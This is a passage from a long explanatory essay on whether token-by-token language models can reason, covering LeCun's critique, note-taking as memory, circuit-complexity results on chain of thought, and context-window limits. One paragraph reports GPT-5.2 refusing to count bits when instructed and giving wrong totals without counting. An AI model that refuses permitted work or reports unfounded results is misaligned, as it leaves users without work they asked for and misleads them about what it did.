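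LeCun's argument about compounding errors also applies to his own design. A planner that predicts 50 steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next. If every step had a 1% chance of an error that later steps couldn't repair, only about 60% of plans would be sound. LeCun favors planning at several levels, which should help. Someone going from New York to Paris first decides to fly, then works out how to reach the airport, and never plans the whole trip as a series of muscle movements. A robot can also observe the world again after each action and replan. These remedies are sensible, but they work by allowing recovery from errors, which LeCun's formula assumes is impossible for language models.

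His view of chain of thought has a stronger and a weaker version. In the interview with Gamble, he says that language models lack "any ability to really search for an answer". He also calls chain of thought a very inefficient way of pushing them toward reasoning. The second claim is much easier to defend. Like Lunt's concession about scale, it implies that reasoning is possible but takes a lot of resources.

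LeCun separately objects to learning from text, on the grounds that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through vision as a large language model gets from its pretraining text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and roughly two million optic nerve fibers each carry about a byte per second, which comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text. But one moment of vision is usually very like the next, so the byte count overstates how much new information the child receives. The objection also supports training on video, which a transformer can do, so it gives no particular reason to abandon token-by-token generation.

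Proposals for a new design differ in how much they would change. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* places both LeCun and Marcus among those who think the field took a wrong turn with language models and transformers. LeCun expects to stay within deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine it with something else. Researchers are also building networks that loop, revise whole passages or explore branches, and many of these networks keep much of the transformer.

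The same post argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't put AGI far in the future. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years (3/(9 + 3)) and a 50% chance within nine. The rule doesn't account for how hard the problem is, so I would treat these numbers as a reason not to assume a long delay rather than as a forecast. The post also predicts that AI companies won't pursue new paradigms as long as scaling keeps working.

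### The whole system

People don't judge a mathematician by how much of a proof fits in working memory, because mathematicians can take notes, look things up, run programs and ask colleagues. A language model can do much the same if the software around it, called a harness, lets it write files, run code and hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. The model then doesn't need to fit the whole problem into one context window.

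Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, traces this change to Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic launched in early 2025. Claude Code keeps extensive notes in text files, which the model can read when it returns to a task. Thompson calls this a very crude form of memory, but thinks the crudeness may not matter much. Writing things down also let human culture advance far faster than biological evolution would have allowed.

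An ordinary file also solves Newman's problem of the to-do list that only grows, because the model can delete lines from the file even though its context remains append-only. Newman's other concern, that models would need to learn what to store and when, remains more relevant.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, explains why it is difficult for a model to write notes that a fresh copy of itself can use. The model has to work out what it knows that the copy wouldn't, and say it in very few tokens. The copy then has to recognize when the note is relevant. The post reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up notes unrelated to the conversation.

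The author proposes training for the skill directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, which a new copy would use on further tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the original, but about one in ten would be unrelated, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author calls this a sketch and reports no test of it.

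Counting a model's tools as part of it changes the question from what the network can do to what the whole system can do. A critic can accept this argument and still say that the network has a fixed depth and a finite context window. But critics usually want to draw conclusions about what AI will be able to do, and that depends more on the system people use than on the network alone.

### Are people any different?

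People also speak one word at a time, and can't unsay a word once someone has heard it. If producing output this way made hard thinking impossible, people couldn't do it either, so the simplest form of the critics' argument fails. The comparison doesn't show that people and models think alike, since a person can silently try out a sentence and drop it before speaking.

Barenholtz, in *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, suggests that human thought is also autoregressive, with each step depending on earlier context and older context fading. If so, text written by people would reflect their weak memories, and models would learn from it to skip steps and give up early as people do. Some of the models' failures would then come from human habits, and longer context windows alone might not fix them. Barenholtz offers this as a hypothesis, without an experiment to test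 it.

The comparison is better supported for memorized material. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a passage on remembering songs that says each word sung "provides cues for later words". This sounds like autoregressive generation. But a singer who has performed a song hundreds of times is recalling it, and critics already grant that language models are good at recall.

Models can keep far more information available at once than people can. *Prosaic Continual Learning* puts human working memory at around ten objects, while the productivity writer David Allen, quoted in Stratechery, puts it at two or three. A large context window holds a million tokens. Barenholtz adds in a postscript that people solve long puzzles with mental images and pen and paper, so a fair test would either give the model similar aids or take them away from the person.

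The comparison does not hold for learning. People's brains change as they work on a problem, and after a few weeks they can understand ideas that meant nothing to them at the start. A model's parameters stay the same however much it writes. In an example from Stratechery, Thompson was planning a home server in August 2026 with a Claude model whose training data ended in January, before a steep rise in memory prices. The model kept basing its recommendations on the old prices and urging him to wait for prices to fall.

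Byrnes, in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, treats this as a real limitation of language models, though he warns against concluding that such models could never scale to superintelligence. He imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't build on what it read. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work through all of these again in the layers of a single pass. In his view, writing notes wouldn't help, because on the next pass the model could no more follow the notes than the textbooks.

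Defenders reply that some explanations are much easier to follow than others. A model might describe a matrix in a way that suits its own early layers so well that they could represent the idea immediately, so the later layers could build on it. The stored keys and values would then partly substitute for updated parameters. Reinforcement learning could reward such explanations, although the defender who made this argument agreed that current models are bad at producing them. Nobody had run Byrnes's experiment when he proposed it, and it seems to me the most informative one available because, unlike most tests of reasoning, it would separate new understanding from the recall of old material.

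How much this matters depends on how much new understanding a job requires. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that most jobs mainly need local facts, which fit in notes. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, a model that adds 10,000 tokens of permanent notes a day could run for 50 days before filling the other half, or 500 days at 1,000 tokens a day. By then a new model would probably have replaced it and could inherit and condense the notes.

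In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the opposing case to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that a video editor who has spent six months with a client understands things a model can't easily pick up. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Amodei replied that broad training combined with a context window of a million tokens may already be enough, and that lengthening the window is an engineering problem. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) suggests a practical test. An AI that learned as people do should be able to find useful work almost immediately, as skilled immigrants do in a new economy.

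### What would change their minds

LeCun already grants that language models do well at mathematics, so mathematics is largely outside the dispute. After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*). Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, so the joke works only if "drive" means driving anywhere after a few hours of practice, as a teenager can. In his November talk, he proposed a general version of this standard, judging machines by how quickly they learn tasks they haven't trained on.

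The other disagreements also depend on observable facts. The tests below follow from the arguments, though not all the parties have agreed to them.

| Point in dispute | Critics should change their minds if | Defenders should change their minds if |
|---|---|---|
| Can written steps make up for a fixed number of layers? | Models solve ever longer chains of dependent steps by writing more | Extra writing stops helping, while networks with internal loops keep improving |
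| Does an append-only transcript prevent good revision? | Models drop a bad approach as readily late in a long transcript as early on | Old mistakes keep misleading models that have trained to correct them, and deleting the mistakes cures it |
| Do rewards for checkable answers teach general reasoning? | Training on mathematics and code brings similar gains in work that no program can grade | The gains stay within mathematics, code and other checkable work |
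| Can notes replace changes to the parameters? | A fixed model masters a subject missing from its training, using only textbooks and its own notes | It fails with good notes, but succeeds once developers train it on the same material |
| Does planning require a world model like LeCun's? | A language model learns unfamiliar physical tasks about as fast as a person | A JEPA system learns them with far less training than any language model needs |

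## What a fixed number of layers can compute, with and without written steps

Whether written steps can make up for a fixed number of layers is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have answered much of it. They treat the transformer as a kind of computer and ask what it could compute with the best possible parameters. Any limit they find this way comes from the architecture, so training cannot remove it.

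### One forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a model answering in a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

TC0 is the set of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of gates that each take some bits and output one. In TC0, a gate can take any number of bits and output whether at least k of them are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The circuit's depth, the longest path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets. These circuits can still add, multiply and divide long numbers, so this limit doesn't explain why GPT-4 got 1405 × 1421 wrong.

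The intuition behind the proof is that a layer consists of basic arithmetic operations, each of which a threshold circuit can do in a fixed depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers makes a deeper circuit, but its depth is still fixed.

The theorem assumes that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and models typically use 16 or 32 bits. A number with about log n bits can identify any position in the text but can't store the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers are universal computers allowed infinite precision, which makes it possible to store the whole text in one number.

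The limit doesn't depend much on the exact number of bits of precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond anything practical. Li and colleagues considered a less precise model, which uses a constant number of bits and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. The class of problems it can solve is smaller than TC⁰, and on a long enough input it can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

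Adding parameters at the same depth doesn't get a model out of TC0, because the class already allows enormous width. Li and colleagues prove that the limit holds even if the size of each token's vector grows as any fixed power of the input length. They also show that, within the class, wide models can solve problems that narrow ones can't. Going from 61 layers to 126 doesn't change the class either, because the number of layers still doesn't grow with the input, but the deeper model may handle longer inputs before it fails.

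If some widely held conjectures are true, the problems outside TC0 include solving systems of linear equations, checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and planning in general. These results concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a particular model might solve every case up to some size, and that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output.

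They trace the limit to the network's processing of all positions at the same time, the feature that made transformers practical to train on a huge scale. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar weakness, and call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### Five objects and a long list of moves

The task is to find the order of five objects in a row after a list of n moves. If the row starts as ABCDE, swapping the first two objects gives BACDE. Moving the last object to the front then gives EBACD, and reversing the row after that gives DCABE.

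With written steps, the model can write the current order after each move. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next move, so the work per step doesn't grow and a small fixed number of layers is enough.

A model that answers in one pass has to get from the list to the final order without writing any steps in between. Two moves in a row amount to a single combined move, so the model needn't apply them one at a time. A circuit can combine moves 1 and 2, moves 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, then keep combining the results in pairs until one move remains. A list of 1,000 moves takes ten rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

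Nobody has proved that there is no cleverer method. The best evidence is a theorem by David Barrington from 1986, which concerns a class called NC1. It contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. Barrington showed that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a reordering problem with five objects. If a fixed-depth threshold circuit could solve that problem for lists of any length, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, and the claim that one pass is not enough rests on this unproved conjecture. (Five is the smallest number that works. With four objects, a fixed depth is enough.)

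Wide agreement among theorists is weaker evidence for a conjecture than it was a year ago. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular conjecture about how long some hard problems must take. In November their models also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. Neither result settles whether TC0 is smaller than NC1, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October list with 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, has no title that indicates an answer. If the two classes are equal, the reordering example fails, but harder problems such as linear equations could still lie outside TC0.

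With the pairing method, doubling the number of layers squares the length of list a model can handle. If ten rounds' worth of layers are enough for 1,000 moves, 20 rounds' worth are enough for a million. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can handle the reordering problem at any length, along with every other problem that involves tracking one of a fixed number of states. Such a transformer can also work out whether two points in a network are connected. In the paper's experiments, the depth that models needed to learn such tasks closely matched the theory.

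So a model with 100 layers might, in theory, have enough depth to track five objects through a list that fills a million-token window. The one-pass limit is more serious for problems without such a shortcut, like repeated squaring, where you square a number, divide by a prime, keep the remainder, and then square the remainder. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that certain versions of this can't be sped up by doing the steps in parallel.

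Li and colleagues trained small transformers on five-object reordering and repeated squaring. In most of the reordering tests, models that answered directly were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task even with few layers. With written steps, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring.

The written steps helped because the models could read their intermediate results back in, not just because the steps gave them more information during training. To test this, the researchers trained another group of models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models did worse than the ones that wrote their steps, and much worse when they had few layers.

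### How many written steps it takes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering. They compare it with a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. If TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) the set that a transformer can solve with about t written tokens, then

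TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)

If the machine can do something in t steps, some transformer can do it by writing about t tokens. Conversely, if a transformer writes t tokens, an ordinary computer can imitate it in roughly t² + n² time.

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | If n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
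| About n | 1,000 | All problems that involve tracking a fixed number of states, such as five-object reordering |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues explain why the ten written steps in the second row add nothing to what the model can compute. If a model writes ten tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of thought. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written. With 1,000 tokens, the number of possible chains has about 300 digits, and this method no longer works.

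The last row matters most to the debate about linear reasoning. A problem is usually considered efficiently solvable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, and such problems include linear equations and the other examples that one pass probably can't handle. The model still has a fixed number of layers and can still only add to the end of its text.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that any real model has them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a slightly unusual transformer, in which a position can't attend to itself and each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input. Li and colleagues prove a similar result by having the model compute one gate of a circuit per token, but they store the circuit's wiring in the network's position markers and need a different network for every input length. Training might never find such a machine, even though a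 programmer could build it by hand. Running a large model a million times for an input of 1,000 tokens would also take a great deal of computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that so many passes would be practical.

### A limit on what gets across

TC0 is a poor guide to which simple problems language models get wrong. A single threshold gate can determine whether a string of bits contains more 1s than 0s, so this is about as easy as a problem in TC0 can be. Yet models that answer directly do badly on it.

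Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, suggest that the bottleneck is communication within the network. Their model splits the input at any point into an earlier part and a later part. Because attention only looks backward, the network has to process the earlier part without any information about the later part. Only a summary of the earlier part, at most *a* bits long, and at most *b* of its individual tokens, which can be selected based on the later part, can then cross the split. Computation on both sides is unlimited. A problem counts as easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and as hard if *a* or *b* has to grow with the length of the input.

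Looking up the token at a given position is easy because only one token has to pass from the first part of the input to the second, but counting is hard. Suppose the first part has eight bits and the summary has three. The first part can contain from zero to eight 1s, which is nine possible counts, but three bits can distinguish only eight. Two different counts must therefore produce the same summary, and for some second part, one of those counts gives a majority of 1s and the other doesn't. The model gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one wrong. Letting the second part look at a few tokens doesn't help, because the proof uses inputs filled with extra tokens that look the same in both cases.

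The reordering problem, by contrast, is easy in the bandwidth model but probably impossible for a fixed-depth circuit. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so the summary needs only seven bits however many moves came before. The results differ because TC0 restricts the number of sequential steps, while the bandwidth model ignores steps and restricts how much information can be communicated.

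Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without chains of thought. Most of the models did well on the easy problems at all input lengths. On the hard ones, accuracy fell quickly as inputs got longer, and at length 200 even the large models did no better than guessing. The same pattern appeared in more ordinary tasks, where models could find the one negative hotel review in a collection but had trouble determining whether most of the reviews were positive.

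Larger models usually did better, but none avoided the decline. The researchers infer that the effective bandwidth of current models is small and doesn't grow with the input, though they don't know why. This is a hypothesis about trained models, since a transformer could in theory carry far more across the cut.

Written steps remove the bandwidth limit as well. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with a chain of thought, a summary of two bits and a selection of three tokens are enough for any problem a computer can solve, because simulating one step of a Turing machine requires very little information. In their tests, a chain of thought of about 250 words helped a little. OpenAI's o3, which had no limit on the length of its reasoning, did extremely well and sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

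### The minimum length of a chain of thought

Reasoning tokens add delay and expense, so it matters how few a model needs. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that three problems that are hard in the bandwidth model need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. The first is the majority question. The second is whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of some number m. The third is whether the one-way links in a list lead from one given point to another.

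The proof extends the counting argument above by constructing two inputs that have different correct answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step of its chain of thought. The model therefore writes the same reasoning and gives the same answer for both. Such a pair always exists when the chain of thought grows more slowly than the input.

In the bandwidth model, a chain of thought that simply copies out the input can solve any problem, including ones that no computer can solve. This is because wherever you cut the text, one side contains a complete copy of the input, and each side has unlimited computing power. The model therefore can't be used to show that a short chain is enough, so Tomlinson and colleagues use a stricter version for that. The lower bounds still hold, because a limit on a more powerful model also applies to weaker ones. But they depend on the hypothesis that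 bandwidth is small and fixed. A transformer built by hand could answer the majority question in one pass by averaging the bits, without writing anything.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.2 on all three problems, with inputs of 5 to 101 items and 500 examples of each size. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. At the low, medium and high reasoning settings, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used far more tokens, between 8,000 and 9,000 on the two list problems at the largest size, but answered only about 75% of the larger majority questions correctly.

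To test how much of this writing was necessary, the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to think in a set number of words. On the triplet and network problems, 50 or 100 words only partly closed the gap at the largest size, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy. GPT-5.2 could therefore have written much less than it normally does, but no fixed amount would be enough for every size of problem. Even 200 words would presumably be too few for a large enough network.

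On the majority question, GPT-5.2 often refused to count the bits one by one when told to, or gave a wrong total without counting. It did this even though the researchers had described a correct method in the prompt and the model probably used something like it in its internal reasoning.

### What a model can learn

GPT-5.2's failure to count is a small example of the gap between what a transformer can express and what a trained model does. The theorems about chain of thought concern only what a transformer could do with ideal parameters. They don't show whether training finds those parameters, or whether the parameters keep working on problems longer than any in training. Li and colleagues' success in the reordering experiment doesn't answer the second question, because they trained a new model for each list length and tested it at that same length.

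*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized learner that studies worked examples up to some length and then picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. Earlier work showed that such a learner succeeds on longer examples if a short program in the language C-RASP can describe the task. These programs work mainly by counting symbols and comparing the counts.

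Kraus and colleagues prove that if such a program can produce the chain of thought, the problem it solves is in TC0. For problems outside TC0, their learner will therefore fail on some longer inputs no matter how long its training examples were. This holds if the model has a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking positions. A chain of thought can still take a transformer beyond TC0, as the earlier theorems show, but under these conditions the model can't be relied on to learn a method that works at every length.

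In the reordering problem, for example, the model has to find the 38th move in the list after writing the 37th order. The list repeats the same few moves, so the model can't identify the right one from its text and has to rely on its position. If the model was trained only on lists of 30 moves, this may fail at the 38th.

The first of two remedies is to add numbered labels. The list becomes "1 swap the first two, 2 move the last to the front", and the model writes each order with its number. To continue after order 37, it looks for the label 38, which occurs only once in the list. Kraus and colleagues call these labels signposts. In training, the labels on a short list start from a random number, so the model also practices with labels that would otherwise appear only in long lists.

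Labels don't help when a value changes several times, because the same label then appears several times and the model has to find its latest value. The second remedy is to record each change along with the old value. Suppose a variable starts at 0. One program sets it to 1, then 1, then 0, and another sets it to 0, then 1, then 1. If the model records only the new values, both histories contain two 1s and one 0, so it can't tell them apart by counting, although the final values differ. If it records only real changes, the first history is "0→1, 1→0" and the second is "0→1". The model can now find the current value by counting how often the variable became 1 and how often it stopped being 1. Each happened once in the first history, so the value is 0. In the second, the variable became 1 once and never changed back, so the value is 1.

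With both remedies and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, the learner can master simulating any Turing machine at any length, using a chain of thought only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time. No real model has an unlimited supply of labels, but a context window of N tokens requires only about N/2 of them.

Kraus and colleagues trained small models with six layers and 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60.

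| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | Fails on longer inputs | Works at twice the training length when it records changes |
| Reordering five objects | Generalizes much less well | Works at 1.7 times the training length with labels, and better still with both remedies |
| Is a logical formula true? | Generalizes much less well | Improves markedly with labels |

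These results come from the three best training runs in each case, so they show what the remedies make possible rather than what a typical run achieves. They also extend only to twice the training length, not to arbitrary lengths. But the same ideas helped three existing models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had no special training. When the examples in the prompt used ordinary numbers as labels, the models generally did better on the reordering and logic problems, especially the longer ones. They were also better at giving a variable's final value when code comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" recorded each change.

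It is harder to judge how far the negative theorem applies to commercial models. The theorem concerns a learner that imitates worked examples and then faces much longer ones. A developer can train a model on long chains of thought, and may never need a method that works beyond the length of the context window. Still, the theorem gives a reason to expect trouble when a task is much longer than anything in training, and Kraus and colleagues cite many experiments in which accuracy fell sharply as chains of thought got longer. The theorem also suggests that part of the trouble comes from how models write down their work, which is much easier to change than the architecture.

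### Serial, append-only or non-branching

A single forward pass does a huge amount of work in parallel and is limited only by how few steps it can take in sequence, so "linear" is nearly the opposite of an accurate description. Written steps make up for this limit, and they are linear in the sense that they come one after another. The theorems support the claim that language models need this serial reasoning for some problems, and need more of it as the problems grow. They give no reason to think serial reasoning is weak, since with enough steps it can solve every problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

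The append-only sense of "linear" gets less support. A Turing machine repeatedly overwrites its tape, but a transformer can simulate one by only adding text, writing about one token per machine step. Kraus and colleagues propose a record of changes that works like an accountant's ledger, where a new entry corrects an old one without erasing it. This answers the objection that revision requires editable text, but not the objection that old mistakes mislead a model, because the machine in these proofs never makes mistakes.

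None of the theorems rules out branching, since a model can carry out a backtracking program in written steps. Some searches would take too many steps to be feasible. As Tomlinson and colleagues note, no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve the hardest of these search problems unless P = NP, but the same limit applies to every ordinary computer program.

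## What a finite context window rules out, and how systems work beyond it

Theorems about chain of thought usually assume that a model has access to everything it has written. A real model loses access to its earliest text once the total exceeds its context window. If a model with a 100,000-token window writes a million tokens, it generates most of them without access to its opening steps. The effect of this limit depends on how much of the earlier text the later steps require.

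### The window as working memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, made this precise for an idealized transformer. They fixed the number of parameters and the precision of each one, and let only the window grow with the input. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. Let WINDOW[s(n)] be the set of yes-or-no problems such a model can solve with a window of about s(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input. Let SPACE[s(n)] be the set that a Turing machine can solve using about s(n) cells of its tape. Then

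WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], if s(n) ≥ n

The condition means that the whole input fits in the window at the start. The model can write for as long as it likes.

In one half of the proof, a Turing machine imitates the model by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, working out the next one, and erasing the oldest. In the other half, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue and use the Post machine, a simple theoretical computer from 1936 that can compute anything a Turing machine can. At each step, a Post machine takes a symbol from the front of a queue and can add one at the back.

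Adding 1 to a binary number shows how this works. Suppose the model has a window of three tokens containing 1 1 0, which means 3 when the lowest digit is written first. The model starts with a 1 to carry. The oldest digit in the window is 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next digit is also 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. The last digit is 0, so it writes 1. The full text is now 1 1 0 0 0 1, but the window contains only the last three digits, 0 0 1, which means 4. The model has updated the number in its window by appending tokens, without changing any existing ones.

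Li and Wang's transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Each token records a symbol and the machine's state, such as whether there is a 1 to carry, so the model can compute the next token from the oldest and newest ones in the window. Newman complained that the oldest tokens drop out first, whatever they contain. That rule is useful here because the model copies whatever it still needs and lets the rest drop out.

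The theorem implies that the window has to grow with the memory a task needs, not with the time it takes. To count to about a trillion with a 40-digit binary counter, the model would have to write some 40 trillion tokens, but it would need a window of only about 40 tokens. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, by contrast, all the written steps stay in view, so a longer computation needs a longer window. The difference is large for problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Solving it takes little more memory than recording the current position, but theorists widely believe the time required can grow faster than any fixed power of the puzzle's size.

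Saving memory this way requires writing more tokens. If a Turing machine takes t steps and uses s cells, the model writes about t × s tokens, because simulating a single step can take a full pass through the queue. Li and Wang leave open whether about t tokens would be enough. As with Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, training might never produce such a transformer. The theorem does show, however, that a model can't complete a task that needs more memory than its window provides, no matter how much it writes, unless the system can store text somewhere else.

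### Three ways to handle text that doesn't fit

A system is Turing complete if it can compute anything that a computer with unlimited memory can. Li and Wang call their transformer Turing complete, but Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a model whose window grows with the input is a series of models, one for each input length. The models people use have a single fixed window. Cui and colleagues therefore fix the network, its precision and its window, and ask what the whole system can do with inputs of any length. The answer depends mostly on context management, the rules that decide which tokens the model sees at each step.

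| What happens to text that doesn't fit | Power of the whole system | Can it check whether two strings of any length match? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces older text | At most a finite-state machine | No |
| Text waits in a queue, and one token joins for each that leaves | A Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | Yes |
| Text stays in a memory that the model can read and change | A full Turing machine | Yes |

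When the context window is nearly full, many coding tools, including Claude Code, have the model summarize its contents, replace them with the summary, and continue working. Any information the system keeps about the earlier text must then be in the window. Because a window of fixed size has a finite number of possible contents, the system is at most a finite-state machine, a machine with a finite number of possible states.

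A finite-state machine can't check whether two strings match for strings of every length. Suppose a machine with 1,000 states reads one string, then a separator, then a second string. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. If the second string is one of those two, the machine gives the same answer whichever of them it read first, and one of those answers is wrong. Adding states only makes the problem start with longer strings. For similar reasons, the machine can't recognize palindromes of every length or check every binary addition.

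The second method keeps the text in a queue outside the window. At each step, the model reads the first few tokens, and the system removes the first token and adds the model's output to the back. The model can compare two strings by going through the queue repeatedly, each time crossing off the first remaining letter of each string if the two letters match, so strings of 100 letters take about 100 rounds. The queue never gets longer than the input, so memory is proportional to the input's length. Cui and colleagues prove that this system can do exactly what a Turing machine with that much memory can do, and that a window of two tokens is enough.

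Their proof builds on Schuurmans and colleagues' *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), which shows that the remaining limit disappears if the model can write up to two tokens per step. The queue can then grow during the computation, and the system can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already reached that conclusion for a fixed model with an external memory it could read from and write to. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which an existing language model carried out every kind of single step that a Turing-complete programming language requires. As Cui and colleagues point out, Schuurmans didn't prove how a transformer would perform those steps.

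Results like these can overstate what the model contributes. If the software around it can run Python, the whole system is Turing complete regardless of the model, because Python is. Cui and colleagues rule this out by allowing the context manager only simple operations, such as moving a token from one end of a queue to the other.

### How limiting is a finite number of states?

A model with a finite context window is a finite-state machine, but it can have a very large number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible contents. Every physical computer also has finite memory, so a laptop is strictly speaking a finite-state machine too. It can't compare strings of unlimited length either, but it can still compare the files people use in practice.

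The amount of memory matters more than the fact that it is finite. A window with that many possible contents holds about two megabytes of information, while a 2,000-token summary holds at most about four kilobytes. If a system replaced one string of random letters with such a summary before reading a second string, it couldn't reliably compare the two if they were longer than about 7,000 letters.

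Few tasks involve random letters, and most don't require every detail of what came before. A summary is enough if the model can tell which details it will need. The summary can fail long before it runs out of room if the model leaves out a detail that seemed unimportant at the time.

### Keeping a long text coherent with a short window

In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model has to remember while it writes. They invented a language in which every text comes from a hidden tree. The value at the top is either +1 or −1, which can represent the text's overall position on a question. Each of its three children copies that value with a probability of 90% and otherwise takes a random value. Each child then passes its own value on to three more in the same way. After eight rounds, the 3⁸ = 6,561 values at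 the bottom are the tokens of the text. Nearby tokens tend to agree, and the text as a whole usually leans to one side.

A model whose window covers only a short stretch of this text reproduces the local patterns but loses the overall lean. Gaitonde and colleagues compare this to a long, ambiguous answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that a model without reasoning needs a window that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Otherwise, its output will be measurably less coherent than the real language.

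In a second version of the language, each value is a color, and every child must differ in color from its parent. If each parent has enough children, a model with a limited context window almost always writes a text that no valid tree could have produced. Such a text resembles a program whose functions all compile separately but don't work together.

Reasoning greatly reduces the memory required. If the model can keep private notes as it writes, about log n bits of notes are enough to reproduce the language exactly, where n is the length of the text. The model needs to record only its place in the tree and the values along the path from the top to there. The tree for a text of 6,561 tokens has eight levels, and tripling the length of the text adds only one more.

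Gaitonde and colleagues trained transformers on the language, and the models behaved much as the theory predicts. With a window of 64 tokens, models that kept notes closely matched the statistics of real 6,561-token texts. Models without notes matched those statistics less closely as their windows shrank. In the color version, with texts of 4,096 tokens, models that had small windows and no notes almost never wrote a valid text, while those with notes almost always did.

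Because the researchers put the right notes into the training data themselves, their experiment shows that a model can learn to use very short notes, but not that it would work out what to write down. The proofs also concern an idealized predictor that sees only the previous block of text, and human writing doesn't come from such a regular tree. The result still fits Li and Wang's theorem, because the limit depends on how much memory the task needs, and a long text may need very little.

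### Million-token windows and what models do with them

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a window of one million and the same maximum output. A million tokens is about 1,800 pages.

In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. "Context rot" has since become a common name for the problem.

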